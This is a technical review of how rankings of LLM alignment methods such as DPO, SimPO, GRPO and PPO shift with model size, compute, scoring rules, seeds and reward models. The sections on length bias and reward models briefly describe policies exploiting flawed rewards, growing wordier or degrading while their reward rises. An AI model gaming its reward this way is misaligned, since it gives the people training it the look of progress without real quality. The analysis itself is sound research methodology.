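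SFT stopped improving at about 16,000 demonstrations. PPO matched it under the training conditions and did 42.6% better with unfamiliar objects and tables. PPO's advantage was largest when objects or the arm started in new positions, while the two methods handled changes in appearance about equally well. PPO training included recoveries from failed grasps, which the demonstrations didn't contain. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this robustness requires online training, which takes far more resources.

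### Separating the medium from other causes

| Comparison | Ahead | Relation to text results | Other possible cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Janus-Pro, in-domain | DPO | Opposite to most | Distance from the starting model |
| Janus-Pro, out-of-domain | GRPO, narrowly | Similar to most | Different skills tested |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | GRPO | Similar | Fresher samples |
| Vision-language models | DPO over SFT | Similar with enough data | Earlier instruction training |
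| English speech | GRPO | Similar | Online against offline training |
| Korean speech, listeners | DPO | Similar to overoptimization | Different rewards and labels |
| Robot arm | PPO | Over DPO similar, over GRPO not | More tuning for PPO |

Reward quality and training data can change how techniques rank within a single medium. The two speech studies disagree mainly where listeners judged a quality that GRPO's reward omitted, and the CosyVoice ranking changed when only the source of the winners was changed. A difference between speech and text results is therefore weak evidence that speech itself affects the ranking.

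Online training helps with images as it does with text. The Flow-GRPO experiments isolate this effect best because they include both online and offline DPO. But fresh samples can't explain why DPO beat GRPO in-domain on Janus-Pro, because only GRPO used them there. Data size is the least studied cause. Neither tripling the prompts for Janus-Pro nor using 13 times as many examples for vision-language models reversed the in-domain ranking.

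The medium itself most plausibly affects the rankings in robot control, because actions change what the model sees next. Researchers could test for such an effect more cleanly with images, because Janus-Pro can both generate images and answer questions in text. They could train it with DPO and GRPO on each kind of output, using equal numbers of samples and keeping the trained models equally far from the starting model.

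## Model size and training compute

Studies that compare alignment techniques often use one or two model sizes and train each model for a fixed number of steps, but larger models and longer training can both change the ranking. Li tested the effect of size directly by comparing eight algorithms in one shared codebase, with about 240 training runs on instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Five of the algorithms (SFT, DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO) learn from fixed data. The other three are online relatives of GRPO. SGRPO computes how much each token's probability has changed since the model wrote it, GSPO does this for a whole response, and CISPO limits these changes in a different way.

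### Li's results at four model sizes

Li trained the models for three passes over GSM8K and tested them on its held-out problems. The table gives accuracy in percent under strict scoring. Dashes mark combinations that Li did not run.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
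| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |
| GSPO | 19.9 | 39.6 | – | – |
| CISPO | 0.2 | 5.2 | – | – |

SimPO ranked last among the offline methods at 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B. Li concludes that model size caused its rise to first place at 7B.

Online training also overtook SFT at the larger model size. SGRPO was 1.5 points behind SFT at 0.5B and 3.6 points ahead at 1.5B. Li attributes this to the 1.5B model writing enough correct solutions to learn from. SGRPO sampled four responses per problem and, like GRPO, learns only from groups that contain both correct and incorrect responses. If the model's success rate on every problem equaled its average before training, 58% of groups would be mixed at 0.5B and 77% at 1.5B. This difference may be too small to explain the whole change.

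Each online run needed two GPUs, and Li did not train any online method at 3B or 7B. SimPO therefore ranked first among five methods at 7B, and the method that had won at 1.5B was not one of them.

Outside GSM8K, Li found little difference between the methods, which nearly tied on MATH and scored similarly on three general tests of science questions and common sense. On the general tests, the 1.5B models averaged between 59.0% and 59.5%, compared with 59.3% before training, and the 7B models averaged between 68.4% and 69.1%, compared with 68.9%. Training on school arithmetic barely affected these abilities, which left little room for the methods to differ.

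### How much of the reversal comes from formatting

Strict scoring measures arithmetic and formatting together. At 7B, flexible scoring gives a different order.

| Method at 7B | Strict | Flexible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SFT | 76.4 | 80.3 |

Under flexible scoring, SimPO drops from first to fourth, with almost no lead over SFT and a score 4 points below DPO's. At 1.5B, the two scoring rules differ by at most 1.4 points for any method, and SimPO is last under both. SimPO is therefore well behind DPO at both sizes under flexible scoring, and their order no longer reverses with model size.

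Flexible scoring also makes errors, however. SimPO scored lower under this supposedly more lenient rule, which can happen if the rule extracts the wrong number, such as one the model wrote after its answer. If a problem counts as solved when either rule accepts the answer, SimPO solved at least 85.8%, DPO at least 85.0% and SFT at least 80.3%. These minimums don't show whether SimPO or DPO solved more problems; that would require reading the disputed responses.

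Under both scoring rules, the same data show SFT falling from the best of the five offline methods at 1.5B to the worst at 7B. With flexible scoring, it led DPO by 5.8 points at 1.5B and trailed it by 4.7 at 7B. The test has 1,319 problems, so the standard error of the 7B gap is about 1.5 points. The evidence for SFT's fall is better than the evidence for SimPO's rise, though Li gives the fall less attention.

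Li agrees that formatting drives the result at 7B, and suggests that methods without a reference policy learn the format more freely. SimPO, which has no reference policy, did follow the format best. Li also ranks DPO, IPO and KTO by how much they rely on the reference policy, but this part of the explanation is weak. All three used a reference policy with the same $\beta$ of 0.1, and their formatting gaps differ by only about a point.

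Formatting distorts the 3B results even more. SFT and DPO appear to improve the untrained model under the strict rule, but under the flexible rule SFT lowers its accuracy from 62.9% to 44.3%, DPO to 42.9% and SimPO to 40.6%. The models apparently learned some of the format while getting worse at arithmetic, or at least at giving a final number that could be extracted under the flexible rule.

### SimPO's settings and the low-rank adapters

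Li trained SimPO with a very low $\beta$ of 0.1 and a margin $\gamma$ of 0.5. SimPO's loss stops pushing hard on a pair once $\beta$ times the winner's lead in average log-probability per token exceeds $\gamma$. With Li's settings, that lead has to reach 5, which makes the winner's tokens typically about 150 times as probable as the loser's. Meng and colleagues used a much higher $\beta$ with margins from 0.3 to 1.6, so their largest target lead is 0.8, a factor of about 2.2.

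The gradient gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1, which falls as the model separates the pair better. With a margin of 0.5, a pair the model already separates well, with a lead of 2, has a weight of 0.57 when $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.03 when $\beta = 2$. Li's training therefore continued to weight every pair almost equally, including those the models had already learned.

Others have used quite different values for SimPO. PyTorch documentation gives a default $\beta$ of 2.0. *Dr. SoW* (2024), a study of how to label preference pairs automatically, describes SimPO's training as unstable and searches values of $\beta$ from 10 to 18 for each dataset. But it keeps $\gamma/\beta$ at 0.3, so the target lead is still far below Li's 5. According to *ξ-DPO* (2026), SimPO is sensitive to $\beta$ because $\beta$ sets both the size of the updates and how strongly training ignores pairs that are already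 well separated, and the best compromise depends on the data.

A target that is too large could also explain SimPO's poor results in small models. When Meng and colleagues raised $\gamma$, the win rate in chat first rose and then fell, while the preferred responses became less probable. They warn that the model can eventually degenerate. With tuned settings, SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points in length-adjusted win rate in all four of their comparisons with 7B and 8B models. They did not test a 1.5B model, so SimPO's last place at that size may reflect $\beta$ more than model size.

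The settings alone can't explain the reversal, because Li used the same ones at 7B. But Li updated all the weights of the smaller models in the main comparison and trained the 7B models with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which freeze each weight matrix and train a small addition to it, the product of two narrow matrices. At the rank Li used, 16, a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. SimPO has no reference policy to keep the model from drifting too far, and this restriction may have done so instead.

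Li tested whether the adapters caused the inversion by training three methods with adapters at 3B, and concluded that model size caused it instead. This is some evidence against the adapter explanation, but Li never trained a 7B model without adapters, and the effect of adapters may change with size. Formatting also affected the 3B scores so strongly that they are a poor basis for ruling anything out.

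A bug also fed the offline methods their training examples in the same order whatever the random seed, so supposedly separate runs were usually identical. Li found and fixed the bug, then retrained all five offline methods at 1.5B with three real seeds. DPO's average fell from 51.2% to 49.1% and SimPO's from 43.4% to 38.7%, but the order of the five stayed the same. Li did not retrain the 7B models this way. Each method had two nominal seeds at that size, and for SFT, DPO and SimPO the reported deviation between them is zero. SimPO's strict lead over DPO, about 2 points, therefore rests on one effective run of each, and the test problems alone give that lead a standard error of about 1.4 points.

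### What 20 DPO variants can show

Li also compared 20 versions of the DPO loss at 1.5B parameters, with five seeds each. None was significantly better than ordinary DPO, which averaged 49.8%. SimPO, at 38.2%, was significantly worse. Li advises practitioners to use ordinary DPO and look for improvements elsewhere.

The test could only have detected very large gains. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between seeds. If a variant's scores vary as much, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of

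$$2.3 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{5} + \tfrac{1}{5}} \approx 1.5 \text{ points}$$

Li made 19 comparisons and corrected for them by dividing the usual 5% threshold by 19. With so few runs and such a strict threshold, an observed difference needs to be about 6 points to count as significant. The true difference would need to be 7 or 8 points to have an 80% chance of reaching significance. Li's claim that five seeds are enough to detect a 1-point difference with 80% probability is therefore far too optimistic.

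The best variant, ORPO, averaged 53.9%, 4.1 points more than DPO. A 95% interval for this comparison alone runs from roughly 1 to 7 points, but ORPO was the best of 19 variants, so its lead is probably inflated by luck. All 19 comparisons also share the same five DPO runs, and if those went badly, every variant would look better than it is. ORPO may well be a few points better than DPO on this task, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

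The seeds also make these numbers harder to interpret. Li reports that 12 of the 20 variants finished with the same training loss for all five seeds, yet every variant's accuracy differed between seeds. Identical training should produce identical models, and the tests used greedy decoding, which is deterministic. The standard deviation of 2.3 points may therefore not measure variation caused by the training seed.

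From all the experiments, Li estimates that model size accounts for about 50 points, the broad type of training about 10, using online rather than offline training about 9, and the loss function about 1. The model-size estimate mostly reflects the starting models, since the 7B model already scored 56 points more than the 0.5B one before any of Li's training. The loss-function estimate is hard to reconcile with variants whose scores range from 38.2% to 53.9%.

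### Learning speed and the performance ceiling

Li gave each method a single training length, so a method that scored badly may have needed more time. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, followed reinforcement learning runs for much longer. They used over 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model that solved math problems with checkable answers. All of Li's training runs together took about 176 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues normally exclude the first 1,500 GPU-hours of a run from their analysis because early progress is too irregular.

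Every 100 steps, they measured the share of correct answers on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each. An S-shaped curve described this pass rate well:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$C$ is the compute spent so far, and $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start. $A$ is the ceiling, the pass rate that training approaches but never exceeds. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. $C_{\text{mid}}$ and $A$ can vary independently in the formula, so a recipe that learns fast because its $C_{\text{mid}}$ is small can lead for most of a long run and still end with a lower pass rate than another recipe.

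Khatri and colleagues measured such a case by changing the limit on response length. With a limit of about 14,000 tokens, $C_{\text{mid}}$ was 2,542 GPU-hours and the ceiling was 0.610. With about 32,000 tokens, $C_{\text{mid}}$ was 11,272 GPU-hours and the ceiling was 0.645. The values of $B$ were almost equal, at 1.92 and 1.89. Longer responses take more compute to generate, so the model trains on fewer of them per GPU-hour, but it can eventually solve more problems.

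To find the crossing point from these numbers we also need the starting pass rate. The table assumes that it is 0.30 for both.

| GPU-hours | 14,000-token limit | 32,000-token limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 0.544 | 0.361 |
| 10,000 | 0.589 | 0.453 |
| 20,000 | 0.604 | 0.558 |
| 35,000 | 0.608 | 0.609 |
| 100,000 | 0.610 | 0.640 |

At 10,000 GPU-hours, the shorter limit leads by almost 14 points and has nearly reached its ceiling. The curves cross at about 35,000 GPU-hours. They would cross at about 28,000 if the starting rate were 0.40 instead, and at about 50,000 if it were zero.

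Small errors in the ceilings also shift the crossing point. Khatri and colleagues trained the same recipe three times and put the error margin for a ceiling at 0.02. If the true ceiling for the longer limit were 0.625 instead of 0.645, the crossing in the table would move from 35,000 to about 54,000 GPU-hours. The 0.035 difference between the ceilings exceeds the margin, so the reversal is fairly credible, but the amount of compute at which it occurs is uncertain.

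Batch size follows the same pattern. With a batch of 512, the score had a ceiling of 0.605 and reached half its gain after 2,818 GPU-hours. With a batch of 2,048, the ceiling was 0.645, but the score took 10,909 GPU-hours to reach half its gain. Runs with smaller batches also stopped improving on outside benchmarks while their scores on held-out training problems were still rising, so the choice of test affects how soon the larger batch appears better.

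Khatri and colleagues propose fitting the curve early in a run and comparing the predicted ceilings. In their largest experiment, they fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and predicted the next 50,000 closely. A power law fitted to the same data, without the first 1,500 GPU-hours, wrongly predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem, but the pass rate levelled off near 0.65. The method works less well for unstable recipes, because a smooth curve cannot predict a breakdown. Their run based on DeepSeek's GRPO recipe broke down after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more responses hit the length limit.

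### Recipe details that change the ceiling

Some of the largest differences between recipes came from details that have little to do with which algorithm was used. The programs that generate responses and the programs that train on them round numbers differently, so they compute slightly different probabilities for each token. Computing the final layer in 32-bit precision reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, well over twice the gain from longer responses.

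Such details also interact, so a large lead for one loss function can shrink to near a tie once other parts of the recipe improve. In an early recipe, CISPO had a much higher ceiling than DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO. Khatri and colleagues then combined the best choices into one recipe, ScaleRL, and swapped the DAPO loss back in. The ceilings were now about equal, and CISPO's only advantage was efficiency. Removing the 32-bit precision from ScaleRL also made little difference, at least with the 8B model.

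Tuning changed the performance ceiling as well as the speed of learning. DAPO limits how far an update can raise a token's probability. As the researchers loosened this limit, DAPO's ceiling rose and then fell. CISPO was much less sensitive to changes in its own limit.

Different clipping limits may help explain why CISPO was Li's worst algorithm, with 5.2% at 1.5B, but the best loss for Khatri and colleagues. They capped the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one at 4, 5 or 8 and found no significant difference between the three caps. Li clipped the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2, and 73% to 85% of the ratios fell outside those limits. Khatri and colleagues also found that GSPO's published limits suited their model badly and that GSPO did well with much looser ones. Li's versions of the algorithms may differ from theirs in other ways too, so the two studies probably tested different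 algorithms under the same names.

Once the recipe was stable, a larger model raised the ceiling more than any of these settings did. Llama 4 Scout, which has 16 expert subnetworks and 17 billion parameters active at a time, had a ceiling of 0.71 with ScaleRL. It outperformed the 8B model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

### Dividing a compute budget between samples and updates

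GRPO needs several responses to each problem, and the best number depends on the budget. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied this trade-off in about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments on Qwen and Llama models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They count compute as the total number of sampled responses:

$$C = B_p \times n \times M$$

$B_p$ is the number of problems per update, $n$ the number of responses to each problem, and $M$ the number of updates. With 32 problems per update and a budget of about a million responses, 8 responses per problem allow 4,096 updates, while 512 allow only 64.

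Small groups improved quickly and then levelled off. Larger groups started more slowly but kept improving, so the best group size $n$ rose with the budget. The best $n$ eventually stopped rising, and groups of up to 2,048 gave no benefit over 512.

Larger groups of responses made the model more consistent on problems it could often solve and helped it find a correct solution at all on problems it rarely solved. If the success rate is 1%, a group of 8 contains a correct response about 8% of the time, and a group of 512 does more than 99% of the time.

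The best training objective also depended on problem difficulty. Adding a KL penalty and a bonus for varied output gave the best results on the easy problems but made training unstable on the hard ones, where leaving out both terms gave higher reward.

Cheng and colleagues adjusted the learning rate because larger groups also mean larger batches. Raising it in proportion to the square root of the batch size worked best. Keeping it constant slowed training with large batches, and raising it in direct proportion to batch size made that training unstable. Without an adjustment, a comparison would have favored small groups for reasons unrelated to sampling.

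Khatri and colleagues found almost no effect when they varied the number of responses per problem from 8 to 32. They kept the total batch size constant by using fewer problems as the number of responses rose, and they tested a much narrower range, so the two results are compatible. They also expected clearer differences with larger batches.

The ranking can depend solely on whether techniques are compared at equal data or equal compute. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained 7B models using GRPO with group sizes of 4, 8, 16 and 32. For the same number of problems, groups of 32 always did best. For the same amount of compute, smaller groups did better on low budgets and larger ones on high budgets. The same runs could therefore lead a lab short of problems to choose large groups and a lab short of GPUs to choose small ones.

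### Model size under a fixed compute budget

Tan and colleagues also used GRPO to train Qwen 2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on about 50,000 math problems. They repeated each configuration three times. Their formula for the error rate $L$ (the share of problems the model gets wrong) after compute $C$ is

$$\log L = -k(N)\,\log C + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

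where $N$ is the number of parameters and $E(N)$ sets the starting level. The slope $k(N)$ grows with size but levels off towards $K_{\max}$. For models without instruction tuning, one fit gives $K_{\max} = 0.152$ and $N_0 = 17.4$ billion. Doubling the compute then reduces the error rate by 3.0% of its value at 7B, 6.6% at 32B and 8.1% at 72B.

For most pairs of sizes, the larger model did better at every compute budget. The exception was the 32B model, which at first outperformed the 72B model at equal compute. The 72B model needs 2.25 times as much compute per token, so the 32B model gets more training steps from the same budget. The 72B model improved faster with each doubling of compute and eventually overtook the 32B model.

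This crossing point is hard to predict because the two slopes are so similar. If the 32B model's error rate is 5% lower than the 72B model's at some budget, the fit above implies that the larger model catches up at about 8.5 times that budget. Another of Tan and colleagues' fits to the same family, with $K_{\max} = 0.135$ and $N_0 = 13.1$ billion, gives a factor of 16. Both fits match the data closely, with $R^2$ above 0.99.

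The formula also implies that enough compute would bring the error rate to zero, while Khatri and colleagues found clear limits in longer runs. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues describe an S-shaped formula that also fits their curves well. The simpler formula is probably adequate within the range they tested, but a predicted crossing far beyond that range would depend on the choice of formula.

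Starting from an instruction-tuned model instead of a base model also helped less at the larger size. After training, the instruction-tuned 32B model solved 59.0% of the held-out problems and the base version solved 54.0%. At 72B, the scores were 61.7% and 60.7%. With 500 test problems, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the two 72B models are effectively tied, and even the lead at 32B is uncertain.

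Tan and colleagues used the same algorithm and learning rate at every model size, so their curves don't show whether DPO or SimPO would gain more from a larger model. They also found that the amount of training can matter more than the number of different problems. Repeating a smaller set of problems up to 25 times worked about as well as using fresh problems for the same number of steps, but 100 repetitions caused overfitting. A method trained for only one pass over a small dataset may therefore be far from its best result.

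The gains extended to other math tests, from GSM8K to competition problems. Scores on programming and science questions hardly changed, much like the scores on Li's general tests. Some of the larger models, particularly those with 14 billion parameters, got worse at logic puzzles as training continued.

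## Scoring, tuning and chance, and how to design a comparison that carries over

A small experiment and a large one can rank two methods differently even if the same method is truly better in both. Random variation between training runs, unequal tuning, or a scorer that rewards the wrong thing can cause this.

### How often chance picks the wrong winner

Suppose method A is truly 1 point better than method B, and each method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points. That much variation is realistic. Li's DPO runs varied by 2.3 points, and *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) found deviations of up to 2 points between pretraining runs that differed only in random seed.

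With one run of each method, the measured gap averages 1 point but has a standard deviation of $2\sqrt{2} = 2.83$ points, because the variances of the two scores add. If the scores are normally distributed, B comes out ahead with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{-1}{2.83}\right) = \Phi(-0.35) \approx 36\%$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Averaging five runs of each method lowers the standard deviation of the gap to 1.26 points and the probability to 21%.

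| Runs of each method | B wins by chance | Two experiments disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 36% | 46% |
| 5 | 21% | 34% |
| 10 | 13% | 23% |
| 22 | 5% | 9% |

The last column assumes that a researcher repeats the comparison at another model size, where A is again 1 point better. The two experiments disagree if B wins in exactly one of them. With single runs, this happens nearly half the time and looks like a reversal caused by model size. A larger gap makes such errors much less likely. If A were 4 points better, B would win only 8% of single-run comparisons.

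Luck matters more when many methods are ranked at once. If 17 methods were equally good and each had one run, the top score would average 3.6 points above their shared true score. Adding test questions would not fix this, because it reduces only the uncertainty in measuring each trained model's score.

### Eight offline methods with the same tuning

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026) compared eight offline methods using the same training stages and the same kind of tuning. Two of them, ORPO and ASFT, normally combine SFT and preference training in a single loss and have no $\beta$. The researchers separated SFT and preference training into two stages and added a $\beta$ that scales the preference score.

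These changes had large effects. On AlpacaEval 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, separating the stages raised ORPO's length-adjusted win rate from 14.8% to 24.1%, while DPO scored 23.4%. DPO's lead of almost 9 points over the original ORPO therefore came from the training recipe, not the preference loss. Tuning $\beta$ raised ASFT's summarization win rate by 43 points.

The researchers then tried at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for every method and compared the best results. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are called pairwise because their losses depend on the difference between the winner's and the loser's scores. The other four methods are pointwise, so they raise the winner's score and lower the loser's separately. The table shows win rates on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user prompts, for the 8B model.

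| Pairwise method | Win rate | Pointwise method | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimPO | 21.5% | APO-Zero | 17.3% |
| ORPO | 20.9% | Cal-DPO | 15.2% |
| IPO | 19.1% | NCA | 15.1% |
| DPO | 19.0% | ASFT | 13.5% |

Each figure has a 95% interval of about 2 points on either side, so the order within the pairwise group is uncertain. But all four pairwise methods beat all four pointwise ones. If the type of loss made no difference, the pairwise methods would have a 1 in 70 chance (1.4%) of taking the top four places, since there are 70 ways to choose four methods out of eight. The two groups separated in the same way on Mistral 7B. Whether the score inside the loss was a ratio to the reference policy or the odds of the response made no consistent difference.

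With a 3B model, the two groups were hard to tell apart. In summarization, seven of the eight methods had win rates between 90% and 93%. One of the seven was SimPO, which ranked last in Li's tests on small models. This supports the suspicion that Li's settings lowered its score.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise methods use up some of the model's capacity by continuing to push scores up and down for pairs it already ranks correctly, which leaves less for difficult pairs. This should matter little if the task is so easy that capacity is plentiful, or so hard that neither pointwise nor pairwise methods get far. Their results fit this explanation, but they classed the tasks as easy, medium or hard partly from those same results. The advantage of pairwise methods also may not extend to speech, where the pointwise methods APO-Zero and NCA beat DPO in some of Vu and colleagues'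 experiments.

Equal tuning matters even if the settings have no effect. If scores are normally distributed across runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 24 equivalent settings will score on average 3.9 points above the true value, while the score of a method run once is not inflated on average. A study can avoid this by retraining the chosen setting with new seeds and reporting only those runs.

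### Seventeen algorithms on two tasks

In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (2025), Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues compared more methods but tuned each one less. They trained Gemma models of 2 billion parameters with 17 algorithms in over 3,500 runs. One task was summarizing Reddit posts, with either a learned reward or a rule that combines ROUGE with a length penalty. The other was HH-RLHF dialogue, with a learned reward. For each algorithm, they tried three values for each of three settings, or 27 combinations.

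They recommend GRPO, DPO, IPO, REINFORCE (a simple policy-gradient algorithm) and best-of-N cloning, which trains a model to imitate the best of N samples. The table shows how often a 7B judge preferred each trained model to the SFT model.

| Algorithm | Summaries | Dialogue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
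| Best-of-N cloning | 68% | 58% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

Each win rate comes from 200 prompts, so the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 5 points. IPO's fall of 18 points is too large for sampling error to explain, and the same fall appears with a smaller judge. The task may have caused the fall, but the selected IPO run also used a learning rate ten times as high for dialogue as for summaries.

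Among all the algorithms with published win rates, 114 of the 142 untied pairs (80%) rank in the same order on both tasks. Much of this agreement comes from weak algorithms that lose on both. Among the five recommended algorithms, using the version of REINFORCE with a baseline, only 4 of the 7 untied pairs rank in the same order. The study is therefore better at identifying poor algorithms than at ranking good ones.

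The evidence that the ranking depends on the reward is weaker, because the win rates cover only the learned rewards. The best settings did change with the reward. For summaries, PPO's best learning rate was ten times as high with the learned reward as with the rule-based reward. For most algorithms, the lowest learning rate tested worked best, so testing lower rates might have changed the ranking.

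The judge is another source of doubt. Spangher and colleagues estimate that it is right 70% of the time. If its errors were random, even a model that always wrote the better summary would win only about 70% of comparisons, yet the GRPO-trained model won 75%. This could be luck, but the judge may also make some of the same mistakes as the reward model, since both are Gemma models.

PPO's middling result doesn't contradict the earlier studies in which it beat DPO, because Spangher and colleagues used an online version of DPO, which had fresh samples like PPO.

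### Longer answers and other shortcuts

Judges and reward models often prefer longer responses, even when the extra text adds nothing. This can reverse a ranking if one method makes a model wordier than another. Suppose a judge would choose method B's answers over method A's 47% of the time if they were the same length. If B's answers are longer and the judge's length bias adds 0.4 to the log-odds in B's favor, B wins 57% of the time.

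AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate estimates what the result would be if both answers had the same length. In one comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues, ORPO led DPO by 0.7 points with this correction, while DPO led by 2.2 points without it. Neither lead is much larger than its standard error, so the safest conclusion is a tie. Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, a 2024 newsletter article, describes PPO models that scored well on the corrected measure but were still "extremely yappy".

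Length is a poor guide to correctness. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested a simple verbosity baseline on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. It picked the correct answer 46% of the time overall and only 31% in programming.

Developers can also correct for length during training. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open model, penalizes overlong responses, but only if their original reward is positive. Bradley-Terry rewards have no natural zero, as *Rufus-Air* points out, so adding a constant to every reward would change which responses get the penalty. If a comparison applied such a penalty to PPO but not to DPO, the result would partly reflect the penalty's effect.

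Formatting can mislead a scorer in the same way. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models that explain their choices in words. In one example, a reward model compares two replies to someone upset about a failed presentation. It correctly picks the kinder reply but cites its bulleted list as the reason. A benchmark that checks only the choice would count this as correct, but training on this reward could teach a policy to write more lists.

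Lai and colleagues compared two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose scores differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks. They used each to train the same 8B policy. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse, even though its reward kept rising. On one benchmark, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct choices, against 40% for Qwen3-14B. Unsound reasoning may explain the difference between the policies, but the two reward models also differ in other ways.

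### Do reward benchmarks predict training results?

The choice of reward model can decide how reranking and RLHF compare with DPO, and developers often choose one by its score on a benchmark of labeled responses. To test whether such scores predict training results, Frick and colleagues did the following:

1. They took nine reward models that did well on RewardBench.
2. They sampled 16 responses from Llama 3.1 8B to each of 8,000 prompts.
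3. Each reward model chose its favorite response to every prompt, and a randomly ranked response served as the loser.
4. They trained a separate copy of Llama on each set of pairs with DPO.
5. Users of Chatbot Arena compared the resulting models in blind tests, casting 12,190 votes.

RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated policy, and a 7B reward model did better than a 20B one from the same family. The best and worst policies were 44 rating points apart, so users would prefer the best to the worst about 56% of the time.

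The negative correlation is weak evidence against RewardBench because Frick and colleagues deliberately chose strong reward models, and results within such a narrow range reveal little about whether the benchmark can separate good models from bad ones. Accuracy on a large set of human preferences was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.77. But with nine models, the 95% interval for that figure runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers chose the best of many measures after seeing the results.

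Newer benchmarks predict the results of reranking better than the results of training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used mostly new prompts and asked each reward model to find the one correct response among four. It tested 113 reward models by using them to rerank 16 responses from Tülu 3 8B, and 17 by using them to train the same model with PPO. In the PPO tests, the benchmark identified weak reward models, but those scoring anywhere from 50 to 68 led to similar results. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) trained four language models with 13 reward models each, using the policy-gradient algorithm RLOO. *PRMB* (2026), on counseling dialogue, and *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), on individual users' preferences, made similar checks with fewer reward models, about nine and six respectively, judging by their published statistics.

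| Benchmark | Reward models | Use | Correlation with results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench | 9 | DPO | Negative |
| RewardBench 2 | 113 | Reranking | 0.87 |
| RewardBench 2, in *PRMB* | About 9 | Reranking | 0.63 |
| Personalized RewardBench | About 6 | Reranking | 0.26 |
| Personalized RewardBench | About 6 | PPO | 0.37 |
| Accuracy, in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* | 13 | RLOO | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |

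With only six reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so the figures for Personalized RewardBench are compatible with no relationship. The high correlation for RewardBench 2 is probably partly due to the wide range of reward models tested.

Training dynamics also help explain the difference. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, policy-gradient training raises a response's score within the policy at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. Suppose the policy gives the best response (true reward 1) a probability of 1%, a mediocre one (0.8) 20%, and bad ones (−1) the remaining 79%. The average reward is then −0.62. At first, the mediocre response's score rises at a rate of $0.20 \times 1.42 = 0.28$, and the best one's at $0.01 \times 1.62 = 0.016$. The policy can then stay stuck on the mediocre response for a long time.

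A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 would score lower on a benchmark, but it would steer the policy straight towards the best response. The same mistake would hurt reranking, because the best response is missing from a set of 16 samples 85% of the time, and the mediocre response would then score the same as the bad ones.

The reward model also has to suit the policy. Malik and colleagues found that PPO did much worse when the reward model came from a different starting model, or when its training prompts differed from PPO's. Someone who picked the top reward model on the leaderboard could therefore see PPO lose to DPO and wrongly conclude that PPO is the worse method. With well-matched reward models, the best PPO run beat a DPO model trained on the same preference data.

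### How often a small experiment picks the larger winner

Magnusson and colleagues made the most thorough measurement of how well rankings carry over from small models to large ones, though they ranked pretraining datasets, not alignment methods. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 datasets with three seeds each. They counted how often results from small models correctly predicted which of two datasets would be better at 1 billion parameters, judged by the average score on ten multiple-choice tests.

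Models of 150 million parameters correctly predicted the ranking of about 80% of the 300 pairs of datasets, compared with 50% for guessing, using roughly 2% of the compute. Of the roughly 60 wrong predictions, some reflect noise and others real changes in ranking with scale, but Magnusson and colleagues say the two are hard to separate. Eight ways of fitting curves to several model sizes predicted no better than a single small size for the same compute.

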